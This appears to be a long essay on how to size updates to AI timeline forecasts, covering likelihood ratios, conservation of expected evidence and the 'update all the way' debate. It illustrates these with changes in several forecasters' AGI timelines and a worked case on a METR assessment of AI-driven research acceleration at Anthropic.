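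The horizon example falls almost exactly where people switch from overreacting to underreacting, so an average reader might get it about right. Overreaction is a greater danger with the small items that appear every day. Suppose twenty independent items each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of some claim. Together they justify going from 50% to 87%. By the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their first experiment, people would treat each ratio as about 1.16 and reach 95% after all twenty. A single report with a ratio of 20 also justifies going from 50% to 95%, but by the same formula people would only reach about 88%.

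Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people miss how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. For example, a sceptic who puts 1% on an early breakthrough and sees a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 should go to 9%. A second, independent and equally strong report should take her to 50%. If she dismisses each report because it alone leaves the breakthrough improbable, she will stay at 1%.

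Whether people overreact or underreact to news also depends on what they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants underreacted to information when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same information when forecasting what would happen next. So a forecaster might be too slow to accept that the trend is fast and too quick to raise her forecast of next year's horizon. She can guard against this by first updating her credence in each possible trend and then calculating the forecast from those credences.

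### Small, frequent updates

The right size for an update can be calculated in experiments with cards and urns, but nobody can know it for a real forecast. The best evidence about real forecasts comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 515 people's forecasts on 481 questions, mostly about geopolitics, in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The average forecaster made an initial forecast and one update per question, and changed the forecast by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters working in teams made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

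Atanasov and colleagues grouped the individual forecasters by how often and how far they changed their forecasts, then scored them on a separate set of questions. Those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2, so these are roughly 0.15 and 0.22 on the usual scale. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged also tended to do slightly worse.

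The study found that forecasters generally didn't move far enough. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the Brier scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, and 65% of the forecasters would have scored better with larger updates. Small updates were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction. Forecasters who updated more often had better final forecasts, even though their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

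An hour of training made forecasters more accurate and their updates 12% smaller. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen and to combine several sources, though nobody told them to make smaller updates.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where large shifts are common, such as sport or drug trials, in which a few announcements contain most of the information. AI is somewhere between those fields and the ones they studied. Major releases are few and can be very informative, but the horizon example shows that a single measurement may be weak evidence about a trend. Forecasters should review their forecasts often and use the likelihood ratio to set the size of each move, whether that is one point or forty.

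### Reactions to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people took it as a test of how fast AI was moving. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered the probabilities he had given at the start of the year for the full automation of AI research and development. His probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 fell from about 50% to about 45%.

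Splitting his forecast into periods shows what kind of evidence he thought he had seen. The last column shows the new probability divided by the old one.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

By these numbers, the evidence is half as probable if automation comes before 2029 as if it comes in the four years after that. It is almost equally probable for the two later periods.

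Greenblatt had thought that progress in 2025 might be very fast, perhaps with 50% time horizons reaching eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he saw no very large jump, and the speed-up might have been a single bump when o3 came out. He expected doublings of about 170 days for the next two years. He also thought that steady fast progress made an early plateau less likely, which gave him some reason to raise his forecast for 2033, but not enough to outweigh his reasons against doing so.

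A reader asked Greenblatt why he wasn't over-updating on the release of a single model, GPT-5. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors and didn't alarm the public, rather than the most impressive model it could build. Greenblatt replied that most of his update didn't come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned over the whole year, and he agreed that a different title for the write-up might have been more accurate.

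His answer is good because several large training runs and eight months of measurements are much better evidence than one product. But the reader's objection would have been strong against anyone who relied on GPT-5 alone. Suppose a forecaster at 25% thinks a modest GPT-5 had a 30% chance if automation is coming by 2029 and a 60% chance if it isn't. She would go down to 14%. Now suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was aiming for a cheap model, in which case a modest result was 90% likely whether or not automation is coming by 2029. The chances of a modest GPT-5 become 60% and 75%, and she should go down only to 21%.

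Greenblatt's expected pace soon looked too slow. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised task set. Doubling every 170 days from there gives about 11 hours by May 2026, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month. The gap is mild evidence against his 170-day doubling time, though METR's figures are unreliable for horizons that long. He may still have read the evidence available in August correctly, because a reasonable update can move a forecast in the wrong direction.

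### One model and a changed requirement

A new model can also change a forecaster's view of how good AI needs to be. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work. He cut that to one year, and the AI Futures Project said this was because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive.

This is harder to assess than a change in the doubling time. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, more than ten doublings short of either requirement. A model this useful at 70 minutes is evidence for the shorter requirement only if it would be more surprising under the longer one. Since both requirements are still so far away, it is hard to see why the difference would be large.

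On the other hand, Kokotajlo may not have needed much evidence. If he already saw a 38% chance that the requirement was a year or less, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would have been enough to move his median to one year. If he saw only a 15% chance, he would have needed a ratio of 5.7. When someone is very unsure of a quantity, even weak evidence can cut their median by two thirds.

Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast through its measured horizon, which helped persuade the group that horizons were doubling faster. Using one model to justify both changes is fair only if its usefulness in practice adds information beyond its measured horizon. There was some evidence that it did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. But that revenue also came from earlier models, so it doesn't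 show what was special about Opus 4.6.

Some company researchers the group respects still expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and the group counted this as evidence too. It gave this little weight, noting that many other researchers expect it later. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some people there do think it possible must be slight evidence that one will.

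### When one result is enough

*Read the Sequences*, an online edition of Yudkowsky's essays, advises readers who find evidence against a belief to become slightly less confident in it and wait for more evidence. It makes an exception for exact theories, where a single failed prediction casts serious doubt on the theory. Likewise, one result can justify a large change in a forecast when the forecaster's main hypothesis made that result nearly impossible, a rival hypothesis did not, and measurement error can't explain it.

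In June 2022, the score on the MATH test went from about 7% to 50%. The test has thousands of problems, so luck could not explain a 43-point rise. Before the result, a forecaster might have given 90% probability to steady progress, under which a score of 50% that month had a 1% chance, and 10% to sudden jumps, under which it had a 20% chance. The result should have raised her probability of sudden jumps from 10% to 69%. She had much less reason to change her view of robotics, or of how soon companies would replace their staff.

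A single result can also be strong evidence if the rival trends have had time to separate. In the horizon example, a model exactly on the fast trend after three months would raise the forecaster's credence from 50% to only 54%, because the two trends still predict nearly the same thing. With the same noise, a model exactly on that trend after a year would raise it to nearly 95%. Someone who compares each release only with the previous one will mostly see noise.

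### Deciding on the update beforehand

It is hard to judge how probable a result was once you know it happened. A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down, before the news arrives, what she will believe after each possible outcome.

In the horizon example, she might have asked before the release whether the next model would exceed 10 hours. The chance is 38% on the fast trend and 19% on the slow one, or about 29% overall. Her credence in the fast trend should rise to 67% if the model exceeds 10 hours and fall to 43% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average to 50%, her starting credence, as conservation of expected evidence requires. If they didn't, she would know before the release that some of her numbers were wrong.

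The same calculation helps her choose which questions to watch. A horizon above 20 hours would raise her forecast to 84%, but she gives it a chance of less than 1%, and not seeing one would barely change her forecast. On average, the answer to the 20-hour question would move her forecast by 0.6 percentage points, and the answer to the 10-hour question would move it by 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative questions of this kind about AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build trees of forecasting questions, where each answer changes the forecast on an ultimate question. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000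 before 2100. Metaculus published this question with the four nearer-term questions that were most informative in the study, and asked its users how each answer would change their forecast.

Conditional forecasts also show how people's models differ. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people may find that they agree on how likely an event is but disagree on what it would mean.

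Greenblatt's post contains part of such a tree. He gave about a 25% chance that a model would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks models can complete to double about every 96 days. He thought such a model would make full automation of AI research by 2029 more likely, but still unlikely. His overall forecast for automation by 2029 was 15%, which must equal the average of his forecasts with and without the model, weighted by the probability of each case. If he put 5% on automation without the model, he would have to put 45% on it with the model. A reader who thinks 45% is too high can see where they disagree more than two years before the evidence is due.

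One of Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's main disagreements was whether time horizons would double twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend because growth was faster than exponential. Greenblatt gave this a probability of about 10% or 15%, and Kokotajlo about 35%. METR's later estimate of 89 days since 2024 is close to the faster pace, but it doesn't settle the question, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and a fast doubling time alone can't show that growth is faster than exponential. A better question would have specified the task set and how to tell a steady fast trend from an accelerating one.

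## Whether to jump ahead when updates keep going the same way

A forecaster may size every update carefully and still find, after several years, that nearly all of them went in the same direction. The advice to "just update all the way" means moving at once to where the small updates seem to lead. It is based on a sound rule, but the rule supports it only in special cases.

### The argument for jumping

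Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this complaint in April 2022, after the Metaculus community had brought its date for an AGI question forward by about five years. Jotto999 quotes him as writing that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who reasons by Bayes' rule) means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In his account, the better Bayesian made the whole move six years before, and her beliefs now follow a random walk. He also wondered whether Metaculus forecasts would be saner if the community predicted what its own forecast would be in three years.

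The argument has four steps:

1. My credence today should equal the average of the credences I expect to hold later.
2. My credence has kept rising, so it will probably rise again.
3. The average of my later credences is therefore higher than my credence today.
4. I should therefore move now to where the rise will end.

The first step is conservation of expected evidence, and its proof takes one line. A claim H can be true together with some evidence E or without it, so:

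**P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)**

The probabilities of H on the right are the credences the forecaster could hold after seeing the result, and the formula averages them, weighting each by how likely it is. If she sees a 30% chance of a result that would raise her credence to 80%, and any other result would lower it to 20%, her credence today must be 38%.

The second step is weaker, because a run of updates in one direction may not continue. Suppose a new vaccine is unusually effective. Doctors start with a typical estimate, and each trial raises it. In hindsight every update went the same way, but before each trial nobody knew that the vaccine was unusual, and if it had been unusually bad, the estimates would have fallen. Similarly, if AI is advancing faster than most people thought, honest forecasters who began with late dates will have moved those dates earlier many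 times, without being able to foresee the next move.

The third step fails even when another rise is likely. The rule fixes only the average of the later credences, so one direction can be more likely than the other. In his 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points. The expected rise and fall cancel out, so she should stay at 99% until she reads the paper, even though her credence will almost certainly rise.

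Another problem with the fourth step is that it's hard to tell where the rise will end. A credence that went from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40% can't keep doubling. If she extends the trend in her odds instead, her credence approaches 100% however slow the trend is, so any steady rise would justify certainty. One reader of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* commented that nobody can know what "all the way" means until the updates have stopped.

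### Likely rises and unlikely falls

Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A traveller in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 80% of 10%, or 8%.

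After a mile, there is an 80% chance that she will have seen no sign and raised her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will have seen the sign and dropped it to 0. The average is 8%, so 8% is the right estimate today even though she will probably be more worried soon. Going to 10% now would ignore the chance that she will see the sign. Extending the trend past 10% would be worse, because her next change will probably be a fall to 0 when the waterfall turns out to be small.

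Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI risk follow this pattern. A person who expects AGI but doubts that it will be catastrophic can expect to grow more worried as AGI approaches, then less worried once it proves safe. The waterfall example also shows that there is a limit to how much more worried such a person should get. If the traveller jumps to 50% when she sees no sign, either she has learned something else about the waterfall or her earlier numbers were wrong.

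*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a case in which a probability can rise slowly for years. Someone believes that either AI will cause an apocalypse or somebody will solve alignment first, at some random time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she assigns a 5% chance to the solution arriving in each of the next ten years and the remaining 50% to an apocalypse.

| Years without a solution | Credence in an apocalypse | Chance that it rises next year |
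|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 3 | 59% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 93% |
| 7 | 77% | 92% |
| 9 | 91% | 91% |

In every row, the alternative to a small rise is a fall to 0. She has a 75% chance of seeing five rises in a row, and those rises would not show that she is updating too slowly. If she jumped to 100% at the start, her expected Brier score would be 0.50, worse than the 0.25 she would get by staying at 50%.

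The post shows that a steady rise can be rational, but it doesn't show that people's worry has grown for this reason. One reader doubted that many people with steadily rising estimates pay attention to alignment research when they revise them. If they don't, the lack of a solution can't explain why their estimates keep rising.

In a long reply to complaints like Yudkowsky's, Gregory Lewis showed that a steady trend doesn't require a deadline. In his example, he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance in January 2022 of being re-elected president of France. The next piece of news would move the forecast to 63% if it favoured Macron and 54% if it didn't. For these to average 60%, favourable news must be twice as likely as unfavourable news. It makes sense that favourable news is more likely, because whatever makes a candidate the favourite will tend to show up in later polls too. Five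 equally strong favourable reports would take the forecast to 74%. The chance of five in a row is about 14%, compared with 3% for five heads from a fair coin.

The effect nearly disappears when each piece of evidence is weak. If each report points to the eventual winner only 55% of the time, a forecaster who gives Macron a 60% chance has a 51% chance of moving up after the next report. Ten reports in a row would favour Macron about once in 600 tries, while a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in 1,000. So Lewis's example explains some runs, but a long run of small updates on weak evidence is still suspicious.

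### Being ahead of the crowd

People who jump early often feel vindicated when others catch up. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and a bolder forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd moves towards her as the evidence comes in.

Her score is worse than the crowd's, 0.196 against 0.180, even though she appears to have seen the truth first. (Lewis uses a scale that runs to 2. On the usual scale, the scores are 0.098 and 0.090.) Her nine small gains don't make up for the one confident miss, but her record will look perfect until that miss happens.

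Slow, steady movement is still some evidence that forecasters are updating too little. One of Lewis's readers guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were updating too little as if they were updating correctly, though he admitted he made the number up. With that ratio, someone who already thought it 50% likely that they were updating too little would move to 67%. Most forecasters in the geopolitical tournament also updated too little, but making their updates 20% to 30% larger was enough to correct this. That is a much smaller change than jumping to the end of the trend.

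### When to move now

The argument for jumping is right about a forecaster who already expects an event but hasn't allowed for how she will react to it. Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". In the abstract, she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if she actually saw such a model, she would put the risk at 50%.

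If she trusts that future reaction, her credence today should be 80% of 50% plus 20% of 10%, or 42%. Until she corrects it, someone could profit from her inconsistency. She would agree today to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is frightening. She would agree because she now thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, but if GPT-6 is frightening, she will value it at $50.

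Carlsmith found a similar gap in his own 5% estimate of the risk. But even here, the forecaster should move only to 42%, the average of her possible future views, because GPT-6 might turn out to be unimpressive.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a low credence is to grow. The chance that it will ever become x times as large is at most 1 in x. A person at 1% can have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If she thought she had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, her average future credence would be at least 2%, which is more than her current 1%.

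This makes very low numbers hard to defend. Carlsmith's example is one in five million, a probability of AI catastrophe that he attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad. Someone who holds it must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that any future model, accident or argument will raise her estimate to 1%. A sceptic who says she will go to 1% if a leading journal publishes the case for worry, and who thinks this 10% likely, must already be at 0.1% or more. The same limit applies to people nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% must think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever fall to 99%.

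A forecaster whose earlier number was careless should abandon it. Carlsmith warns against holding a new estimate down to make the old one look consistent.

A large, immediate move is also right when a forecaster has named a specific obstacle and it disappears. Suppose she would put 70% on AGI by 2035 if AI learned to do some particular thing soon, and 5% if it didn't, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. Her overall credence is 18%. If AI does learn it, she should go straight to 70%. She knows how far to move because she set that number before the news arrived. If she moved to 25%, then 35%, then 50%, she would be making the mistake rationalists warn about, which is conceding to the evidence a little at a time.

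The Metaculus forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026 after Gato gave a reason of this kind in the comments on Jotto999's post. He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, so the date might come long after the feat became possible. Gato combined them, which removed most of that doubt. Kokotajlo thought that Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only put together components that researchers had already published. Both points are reasonable, because the components showed that such a system was possible but not that anyone would want to build it.

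### When to move back

A forecaster whose probability keeps rising may also have gone too far already. One reader of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* pointed out that this can happen when a forecaster hears people announce, one after another, that they now believe a claim, because she may be counting the same evidence each time.

Suppose four such announcements each double her odds, taking her from 20% to 80%, but all four rest on one report that justifies only 50%. If she took the advice to follow the trend, she would move towards 100%, when she should drop 30 points.

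A line on a graph can't show which correction she needs, so she has to look at what caused the updates.

| Why the credence keeps rising | What to do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time is removing a way out | Stay at today's credence | Can she name the event that would make it fall sharply? |
| New evidence keeps favouring the claim | Move as each piece arrives | Did the pieces come from separate sources, and could they have gone the other way? |
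| She allowed too little for an event she expected | Move now to the average | Does she react more strongly to expected news than she said she would? |
| A named obstacle has gone | Go to the figure she gave for that case | Did she write the figure down beforehand? |
| She is counting old evidence again | Move back | Do several updates lead to the same report or person? |

### Testing many forecasts at once

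With a long enough record, a forecaster can also test her updating without reconstructing the reason for each change. The first test, which Lewis suggests, is to check whether her later forecasts on a question, such as her tenth, are as well calibrated as her first. If her first forecasts are well calibrated but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, so that events she has raised to 70% happen 85% of the time, she is updating too slowly. He guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

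She can also check whether the size of her updates depends on where she started. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents. An agent is becoming entrenched if its high credences tend to rise and its low ones tend to fall, and it is overreacting if they tend to return towards the middle. The paper says the underlying rule forbids predicting the direction of the next update, which is the same mistake as in the third step of the argument for jumping. The test is still sound, because it looks at average changes.

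*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of how much a person's beliefs move in total. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the current credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at certainty. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

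The proof uses conservation of expected evidence. When a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − q). The average value of q is p, so this difference averages zero.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss lands tails, the credence drops to 0%, and the total movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. These two totals are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

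Thomas Kwa applies this to AI risk in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A person who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement of 0.25, where movement is the sum of her squared changes. A change of one percentage point adds 0.0001, so if all her changes were that small, she would make 2,500 of them on average, or almost five a week over ten years. The same total could come from 25 changes of ten points, or from one jump of 50.

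Lawrence, a reader, objected that evidence may not arrive evenly. If a disaster could happen without warning in any week of the ten years, the forecaster's credence would fall by about 0.1 percentage points in a typical week. Lawrence and Kwa later agreed that frequent 1% changes are consistent with good reasoning under plausible assumptions, but that people shouldn't try to make them. The rule therefore favours neither small nor large steps.

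A forecaster's record can reveal too much movement. One reader of Kwa's post noticed that his own estimate of the risk often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he should expect about 100 such changes, or ten a year over a decade. If he was making one every two weeks, that was 2.6 times as many as expected. But a single record is weak evidence. Under the tightest limit that Augenblick and Rabin could prove, an observer would need to see more than 200 ten-point changes from someone who started at 50% before they could reject correct updating with 95% confidence.

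Critics of slow updaters accuse them of too little movement, which is even harder to prove. A credence that rises from 50% to 100% in 50 one-point steps has a movement of 0.005, a fiftieth of the expected 0.25. But Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. An observer's credence that he will win rises slightly each day without a gaffe and drops to 0 if he makes one. If it starts at 50%, half of such campaigns will produce the slow, steady rise. So we can't tell from a single record with tiny movement that somebody is updating badly.

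Many records together can show that a forecaster is updating incorrectly. With 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and a correct updater's total has at least a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. With 20 questions, these cautious bounds give no lower limit.

Augenblick and Rabin applied a sharper version of the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. This is compatible with the evidence that tournament forecasters made their updates too small, because forecasters can change their minds back and forth for poor reasons and still move too little towards the truth.

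*exploring metaculus community predictions* reports that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on questions with more total movement (a correlation of 0.262). Even perfect forecasters would show such a pattern. The expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast is also p × (1 − p), so questions that start near 50% produce both more movement and worse scores. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that updating makes forecasts worse, as a commenter noted it would if taken at face value.

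### Runs in public forecasts

Most public AI timelines are dates, and these tests don't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that almost any sequence of average values is consistent with correct updating if we don't know how uncertain the person was each time.

Conservation of expected evidence doesn't have to hold for medians, so a forecaster can expect her median to move without having made a mistake. Suppose she puts 60% on AGI in 2028 and 40% on 2040, so her median is 2028. An upcoming report is equally likely to raise the 60% to 90% or lower it to 30%. Her expected credence in 2028 is still 60%, as it should be, but her median after the report is equally likely to be 2028 or 2040. Her expected median is therefore 2034, six years later than her current one.

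Each year without AGI pushes forecast dates later, so a run of updates towards earlier dates needs another explanation. One possibility is that each year without a slowdown in AI progress is evidence for earlier dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress stalls in each of the next five years, and a 50% chance that it doesn't stall in that period. She thinks AGI by 2035 is 80% likely without a stall and 10% likely with one. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 starts at 45%, then rises to 49%, 54% and 60% after one, two and three years of continued progress. A stall would reduce it to 10%.

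Kokotajlo's record shows how extending a run of updates can mislead. His median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, although the question may have changed in between. A straight line through those two points leads to AGI in about May 2023. According to the AI Futures Project, his median then stayed at 2027 for two years before moving to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 by August, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. A line through that year's changes never reaches AGI, because the date was moving later by more than three years per year. By April 2026 he was moving his date for the automated coder earlier again.

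Lifland's reasons suggest that a run of updates in the same direction can have several causes. In 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 because he had new evidence: he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have known things he didn't, or he may have been counting the same evidence twice. By November 2025 his median was back at 2035.

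The Metaculus community has also changed direction. One forum user fitted a line to its forecasts from the start of 2022, found that the date was moving 16 years earlier each year, and calculated that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. In July 2022, the community forecast general AI for June 2036. In September, its date was July 2043, and it later moved back to March 2038.

These swings weaken Yudkowsky's claim to foresight. In May 2022, a month after his first complaint, the Metaculus forecast moved about five years earlier again. He counted this as a successful prediction because he had implied that another such move would come within three years. A critic replied that, over the same period, he would have given an 80% chance to a five-year move earlier and an 85% chance to a five-year move later. Both happened, and predicting them took no special insight into AI.

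"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said of his AGI forecast in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years away in October. If the midpoint of his range kept falling at its average rate from December to October, it would reach zero years away in about March 2027.

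The run of updates in one direction disappears if the sequence starts a year earlier. In January 2025, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Those are almost the same dates he gave in October 2026. By the middle of 2025 he gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to a Turkish news report, Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. So his dates moved later and then earlier again. Even someone who always expected AGI in 2029 would have said "four years" at the start of 2025 and "two or three" by late 2026.

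Demis Hassabis's statements during 2026 are also hard to put in order. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts the five to ten years he gave in January with the "2030 plus or minus a year" he gave about five months later, but in January his definition of AGI included physical skills such as those of elite athletes. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* describes this view as unchanged since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible.

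Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier forecasts. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the run of updates reflects new evidence and how much reflects a change of definition, audience or emphasis. His probability of AGI by the end of 2030, recorded every few months under one definition, would be much easier to interpret. Of these statements, only the 50% from 2025 comes close to such a record.

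## A worked case: the METR report on Anthropic, November 2026

Hassabis gave few probabilities, but the AI Futures Project published full forecasts in August 2026, then updated them in November and explained why. The biggest reason was METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers can therefore examine how much one piece of evidence changed a forecast, and whether a change of that size was justified.

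### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one company and depends mainly on one number. Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. The researchers conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

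The number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three from the past six months, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the last of which finished training in September or October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because of the newer models.

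METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical range. Most of the researchers on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

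They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against an explanation Todd offered in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Claude Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute.

The 1.9 depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if a normal pace was 13 points a year rather than 10, 19 points a year is only about 1.5 times as fast.

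Forecasts of runaway progress depend on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because better models would speed up the work on the next ones. A pace of 1.9 times normal is 0.9 above normal. If AI causes 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Other readings of the report give very different results.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI if it causes half the acceleration | Pace due to AI if it causes 80% |
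|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Nearly everything in the first two rows falls within that range, so a reader who trusts the 1.4 has little reason to be surprised.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates, for example, that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall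 progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is only part of the research work and progress also depends on computing power.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

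METR's conclusions already take the hidden evidence into account, so a reader who accepts them should not adjust further for what she can't see. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is more alarming than what it published, but METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

The analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts, and it matters a lot for forecasts of 2027. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detail.

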